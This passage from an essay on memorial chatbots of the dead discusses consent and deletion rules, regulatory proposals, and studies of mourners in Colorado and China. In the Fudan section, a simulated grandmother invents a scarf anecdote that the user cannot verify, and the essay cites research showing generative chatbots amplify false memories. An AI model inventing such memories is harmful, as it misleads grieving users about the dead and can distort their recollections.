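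Mutual consent raises a question of timing. If the company first asks Simon after the funeral, the request is itself an unexpected message about his dead father. It would be kinder for Henry to ask while he is alive, even though that would spoil the surprise. His youngest grandchildren could not answer meaningfully yet, but they could decide when they are older.

It is also unclear whether the Cambridge paper's recommendations would let Rebecca have the chatbot deleted. The paper describes an opt-out procedure, which ends one interactant's involvement, and a retirement procedure, in which the company deletes the chatbot after a long period without use or at the request of the data recipient who created it. But Henry created this one himself. Rebecca and Simon could stop using it, which would solve Simon's problem, but they might not have the right to delete it. Perhaps they should not, since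 Henry also made it for the grandchildren. Spitale and Germani include stewardship by the family or estate among the features of an acceptable chatbot, which would at least give someone the authority to decide.

### The recommendations and HereAfter AI's practice

HereAfter AI follows some of the Cambridge recommendations, mostly because of how its service works. Its public FAQ and app listing don't show whether it follows several others.

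| Cambridge recommendation | What HereAfter AI is known to do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Seek the donor's consent | The speaker records in the app and decides who may listen | Whether custom versions made from older recordings need the speaker's permission |
| Seek the interactant's consent | Invited listeners register for their own accounts | Whether people who ignore an invitation get reminders |
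| Offer a considerate way to opt out | Listening is free, so a listener can simply stop | Whether a listener can formally close the relationship |
| Retire chatbots with dignity | Customers can cancel by email, and can download recordings if the company closes | Whether relatives can have a dead speaker's collection deleted |
| Warn users about risks | The FAQ and app listing contain no such warning | Whether listeners see one when they register |
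| Admit adults only | The App Store rates the app 13+ | Whether the company sets its own minimum age for listeners |

The age rating is not much of a safeguard because it reflects content such as occasional references to alcohol, not whether a child is grieving.

A warning would be easy to add. The Cambridge paper compares it to the notices that alert people with photosensitive epilepsy before a film, and recommends that companies write it with psychologists and psychiatrists. It also recommends making sure users understand that the chatbot is neither conscious nor alive. Listeners may need less help understanding this when they are plainly hearing old recordings, but a real voice can still upset them. The psychologist Laverne Antrobus, quoted by MyJoyOnline, said that hearing a dead person's voice and words in this way could be "quite discombobulating", and that people would need to feel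 "quite solid" first.

The Cambridge researchers recommend that companies automatically retire chatbots that nobody has used for some time, which conflicts with what Vlahos wants. They mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity, but leave the right period open. They add that maintaining large numbers of unused chatbots could harm the environment. Vlahos worries that such collections will not last long enough. A family might leave a grandfather's recordings alone for fifteen years, until a grandchild grows curious about him, and by then a two-year rule would have destroyed them. Respect for the dead does not require a family to burn old letters because nobody has read them for years. Automatic retirement makes more sense for a system like Stay, which keeps composing new messages in Henry's name, than for recordings that play only when someone asks a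 question.

### Between a ban and medical regulation

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi have proposed stricter rules. They regard a person's digital remains as an "informational corpse" with inherent value, which companies must not use solely for profit. They borrow the idea from the ethical code of the International Council of Museums, which requires museums to respect the dignity of human remains. According to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, the proposal would ban people from using these services to "resurrect" relatives and friends. The University of Cambridge describes it as a ban on simulating donors who had not consented. On that reading, people could still record their own memories for HereAfter AI, but Bianca could not simulate Laura.

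The Cambridge authors reject the ban as unfeasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify a donor's consent. Hollanek has since said that people can build these chatbots with widely available general tools as well as specialist products, according to Polskie Radio's *Ethicist's warning on 'digital afterlife' tools* (2025). A ban on specialist companies would therefore miss many of these chatbots.

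Verification is a weaker objection than it may seem, though. A company could require donors to record their consent while alive and turn everyone else away, which is roughly how HereAfter AI's standard service already works. This would exclude everyone who died without agreeing, which is the purpose of the ban. The authors' real disagreement with Öhman and Floridi may be about whether Bianca should be allowed to have her chatbot.

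Nora Freya Lindemann starts from the mourner's perspective. She proposes regulating these chatbots as medical devices, which would require companies to show they are safe and effective before people use them widely. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska see promise in this but find it too restrictive, and also too narrow because it concerns only chatbots designed to help people grieve. In their own scenarios, Lindemann's rule would cover Paren't but miss MaNana, which offers company and entertainment to a woman who has finished grieving, and probably Stay, whose stated purpose is to pass memories down the generations. Companies could also avoid the rule by choosing how to describe their products. (The App Store lists HereAfter AI under entertainment.) Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska explain less fully why they find the rule too restrictive for adults, and for children they apply much the same burden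 of proof themselves.

In November 2025 Hollanek still described the industry as largely unregulated and its activities as a large experiment. Polskie Radio notes that the European Union's AI Act requires chatbot makers to tell users they are dealing with AI. This rule roughly matches the limit Vlahos set in 2020, but it would not have helped Rebecca or Simon. Hollanek also said that people who make their own digital selves gain some control over how others remember them, but that their families may react in unexpected ways.

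Nowaczyk-Basińska has moved closer to describing something like HereAfter AI as a good use of the technology. Interviewed by Feltman in *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, she called it very risky to use these chatbots while grieving but saw promise in them as "interactive archives", for example for learning from scientists. When Feltman suggested that someone might ask a great-grandmother about her childhood, as a kind of family history, Nowaczyk-Basińska replied "absolutely".

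The same collection of recordings can serve as both a family archive and a mourner's chatbot. Relatives who receive it so that a great-grandchild can consult it in 2060 can also open it on the night of the funeral.

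## Studies of mourners who talked to simulated relatives

Vlahos distinguishes losing a person from losing memories of that person, and thinks a memorial chatbot can help only with the memories. In a 2017 NPR interview, he said that he was not "under any delusion" of having built a robot version of his father, whose death the family still had to mourn. Six years later, he told Bryce that moving on should not require letting memories "become very faded and dull". His own use of the Dadbot fitted this view. In the months after his father's death, he talked to it about once a week, and it usually made him smile or tear up.

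The two losses may be harder to separate than he suggests. Hearing a dead father's voice every week preserves a memory, but it could also help his child avoid accepting his death. Kirsten Smith, a clinical research fellow at the University of Oxford, raised this objection in Bryce's article. She said that several studies link proximity seeking (trying to restore closeness to the person who died) with poorer mental health. It may keep mourners from forming new relationships or an identity without the dead person. It may also help them avoid the reality of the death, which they have to face to adapt.

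Such a link does not establish that seeking closeness causes the damage, because the people suffering most presumably also look hardest for the person they have lost. Smith herself said the technology could be "exciting" if "properly controlled empirical studies" showed that it did no harm.

Part of Vlahos's view is common among people who study grief. Li and Lan's *Remember You* (2026) starts from the theory of continuing bonds, which treats a lasting connection with the dead as a natural part of mourning. Dennis Klass and two colleagues set out the theory in 1996. Nieto McAvoy is less sympathetic. Drawing on the media theorist Wendy Chun, she argues that digital technologies blur the difference between storage and memory and leave out forgetting, which helps make mourning possible. If she is right, some of the fading that Vlahos wants to prevent is useful. But families have long kept photographs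 and letters without obviously losing the ability to mourn, so the dispute is about whether conversation with a chatbot affects mourning differently.

### Two short conversations in Colorado

Until recently, researchers had trouble finding mourners who had used memorial chatbots. Reinboth (2024) reported that Anna Xygkou and Wan-Jou She struggled so much to recruit them for a study that Xygkou doubted there were many.

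Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, avoided this problem by building their own chatbots. At the University of Colorado Boulder, they recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant described the dead person's character and way of talking in a short survey, then joined a Zoom call. A researcher passed each of the participant's typed messages to the language model GPT-4, checked the reply and copied it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message. The researcher edited the replies only lightly and seldom regenerated them.

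Each participant had two conversations, each about 20 minutes long. In one, the chatbot spoke as the dead person ("I remember when we went to the beach together"). In the other, it described the person as a family archivist might. The researchers varied the order of the conversations and interviewed the participants afterwards.

Most people found the first-person version more moving. One 32-year-old woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". (The paper lists her loss as a grandmother in one place but mentions a mother and a sister in others.) Another woman thanked the chatbot for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and another participant thought it was closer to her grandmother, who used to talk at her instead of with her. CU Boulder's *If you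 could chat with an AI ghost* therefore overstates the result when it reports that participants preferred the first-person version "across the board".

According to CU Boulder, all 16 participants said they would use the technology again. Some feared becoming reliant on it, and almost all feared what it would do to other family members. One woman thought her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after a death, might become addicted to looking for an answer.

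The mistakes that spoiled conversations were mostly in how the chatbot spoke. A simulated stepfather called one man "champ", which the real one would never have done, and the man nearly ended the session. The chatbot had his stepfather's background right, but he told the researchers that once it sounded off, he "just couldn't get back into it". A woman whose grandmother would have called her "mija" noticed other Spanish phrases that her grandmother would not have used, but decided to overlook them. Another participant complained that the messages were too long and dry, more like emails than texts. Factual mistakes seemed to matter less. Jed Brubaker, one of the researchers, said that a chatbot that used a grandmother's slang could have a strong effect even without her exact date of birth.

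*AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), published in Science News in July 2026, described a small study in which emotional fit mattered more than perfect accuracy. This is almost certainly the Colorado study rather than a separate one, because Smithsonian Magazine's article on the Colorado work, *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one*, quotes a comment on it that Hollanek gave to Science News. He said that designing these systems ethically requires "more evidence of this kind".

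### Why users may not notice inventions

Manning and colleagues conclude that their participants cared about whether a reply felt right, not whether it was correct. That is probably true, but the study was not a very good test of how people react to false statements. GPT-4 was given only what the participant had told the researchers about the dead person, so it had to make up most of the rest. Participants also often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they couldn't tell whether the answers were wrong. One was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from.

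This may also explain an apparent conflict with what people tell interviewers about such chatbots in general. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, one interviewee expected to find a simulation "ridiculous" if it differed greatly from their memories. The man whose stepfather called him "champ" reacted similarly. An invented story about a grandmother's schooldays doesn't contradict anything her grandchildren remember, so they have no reason to object to it.

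Companies therefore have a strong incentive to get the tone right but a weak one to get the facts right, because customers will complain about "champ" but not about a plausible anecdote that never happened. Customers are badly placed to enforce Vlahos's rule that the software must not make things up, and some might prefer a company that ignored it.

Jack Manning, who led the Colorado study, has a different aim from Vlahos. He told Bucket List Community News that these systems cannot and should not replicate a person, and that "they should replicate a relationship". HereAfter AI hardly attempts to replicate a relationship, since it plays the same recordings to every relative. The Colorado results suggest that a son might well miss having that relationship. He might also be content to hear his father's stories in his father's real voice, but nobody in the study heard a relative's real voice.

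The study also casts some doubt on how much a label can change the way people talk to a chatbot. Participants often addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandparent. They were not necessarily confused. One explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" Vlahos wants an avatar to make clear that it is not the real person, but a user can understand that and still talk to it as if it were.

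The study is very limited as evidence about grief. Thirteen of the 16 participants had been bereaved for at least two years, and ten had chosen to simulate a grandparent. They used the chatbots for one session, with a researcher on camera throughout. Smith is concerned about people who repeatedly talk to simulations of the dead while struggling to accept the loss, and a single conversation five years after a death provides little evidence about them.

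### A scarf that a granddaughter could not remember

Li and Lan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, studied people who had used simulations for longer. They interviewed 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, for 40 to 60 minutes each. All had been talking to a simulation for at least a month, and two had for two years. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot made by ByteDance, at least some of the time. With some patience, they could create a simulation from a description of the person, without using a specialist company.

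Most of the mourners said talking to the simulations had brought them relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked to the simulation about her grandmother and felt forgiven, although she added, "I know it is not real." Friends had sometimes been little help. One told a grieving granddaughter that what was done was done and she had to move forward.

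The users did a lot to keep the simulations convincing. One daughter corrected her simulated father by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man attributed his simulated uncle's forgetfulness to the uncle's age. The daughter also idealized her father, saying she would gradually forget his stern side because "I don't want my father to become like that".

The most worrying case involves a 29-year-old woman, identified as S17, who had spent six months talking to a simulation of her maternal grandmother. She chose to give it warm memories, her grandmother's illnesses and some regrets from her youth, and left out anything that might shame the family. She compared the chatbot to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

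One day S17 showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that S17 had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 did not remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it, "or did the agent invent it?"

The chatbot may have detected a scarf in the picture, or S17 may have told it something similar earlier. Li and Lan do not give enough detail to settle this. But the chatbot had no memory of the day, so unless S17 had supplied the story herself, the software made it up. Even if such a thing did once happen, the reply was no evidence for it. This was harder for S17 to work out than for an outsider, because she heard the story in her grandmother's manner, about a real photograph, knew that people forget small things from childhood, and could no longer ask her grandmother whether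 it was true.

S17 doubted the story, so she had not acquired a false memory by the time of the interview. The danger is that in five years she will remember the scarf and forget where she heard about it. Experiments on other subjects make this plausible. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) put 200 people through simulated crime-witness interviews, using suggestive questions to test for false memories. They compared a control condition, a survey, a scripted chatbot and a generative chatbot, and found that the generative chatbot amplified false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes further work by Pataranutaporn and colleagues on chatbots that slip small pieces of misinformation into a conversation.

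Those experiments were designed to mislead people, and nobody was trying to mislead S17. But a granddaughter might very much want the scarf story to be true, while a crime witness has no particular wish to believe the interviewer.

Li and Lan relied on users' own accounts, with no comparison group and no independent record of what had happened in these families. They recruited mostly online, which they acknowledge may have attracted people already open to the technology. Someone who tried a simulation for a week and hated it could not have taken part. The study therefore cannot establish how often false memories form or whether the reported relief lasts.

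### Ward's argument about mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls it "mnemonic distortion" when a chatbot's "generated misrepresentations of the deceased become incorporated into our memory of the deceased". *Philosophy & Technology* published her paper, *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, on November 3, 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out its argument.

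Ward explains that a language model's reply may repeat something the dead person wrote, extend it to a new subject, or invent something, all in the same style and seemingly from the same speaker. Ward calls this boundary conflation and compares it to reading a biography of an author one knows well. The familiar passages are right, so the reader trusts the unfamiliar ones and cannot tell that someone made up a few of them. Mourners are especially vulnerable to this because people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to trust a source that responds to them, and because grief can impair thinking.

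One could reply that human memory was never very accurate. People imagine what a dead parent would have said, and siblings change each other's recollections. A user of the chatbot service Character.AI, quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), thought simulations were "not really very different" from the old practice of talking at graves and imagining the answers.

Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive and that imagination can alter it, but thinks it matters where the imagined answer comes from. A man who imagines his mother's answer at her grave generally knows that he supplied it himself, while a man who reads it on a screen did not write it and cannot easily check it. Even if a man asks his simulated father about today's news only to feel close to him, he still comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought.

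This is a good argument for Vlahos's rule, and a better one than his own complaint about deception. S17 knew she was talking to a machine, so nobody had deceived her in the ordinary sense, yet she still could not tell whether she had a memory. But Ward has not measured how often distortion occurs and does not claim that it always does. On Ward's account, the risk depends on how the system is designed.

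Recordings avoid much of this problem. If S17's grandmother had recorded the story of the scarf, she might have misremembered the day, but the mistake would have been hers. HereAfter AI can still give a false impression by playing a real answer in response to the wrong question. It could also encourage the selective memory that Li and Lan observed. One of their interviewees said that talking to her simulated grandmother had deepened the memories they shared, and the researchers note that the software keeps returning to whatever the user has put in. If a father records twenty cheerful stories, his grandchildren may come to think he was always cheerful, even though every story is true.

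### No study of recordings and grief

Nobody appears to have published a study of how HereAfter AI, or any other retrieval system, affects mourners. The Colorado and Fudan participants used generative systems, so their results may not apply to retrieval systems. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* puts HereAfter AI and StoryFile at one extreme of the technology because they play back what someone recorded. A retrieval system might be less absorbing because it cannot discuss a mourner's day, and so less likely to encourage the dependence that users fear. But it plays the person's real voice, which could make it harder to stop using.

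Jee tried HereAfter AI while both her parents were alive, and Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tested it on their own memories. Vlahos told Bryce that customers had been greatly moved to hear relatives' voices again, but he was describing his own company's customers, and people who are moved can still grieve badly. CU Boulder says the Colorado laboratory is now working with mental health professionals to study benefits and risks, but does not mention recordings.

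The controlled study that Smith asked for would be fairly simple, and companies would need something like it if governments regulated these chatbots as medical devices. Researchers could find bereaved families who already have long recorded interviews with the person who died. They would randomly give some families an app for questioning the recordings and others the same recordings as ordinary audio files, then compare how the two groups coped over a year or more. That would separate the effect of the software from the comfort of having the recordings. To test memory as well, they could give a third group a generative system built from the same kind of interviews. At the end, they could ask everyone which stories the dead person had told and check the answers against the recordings.
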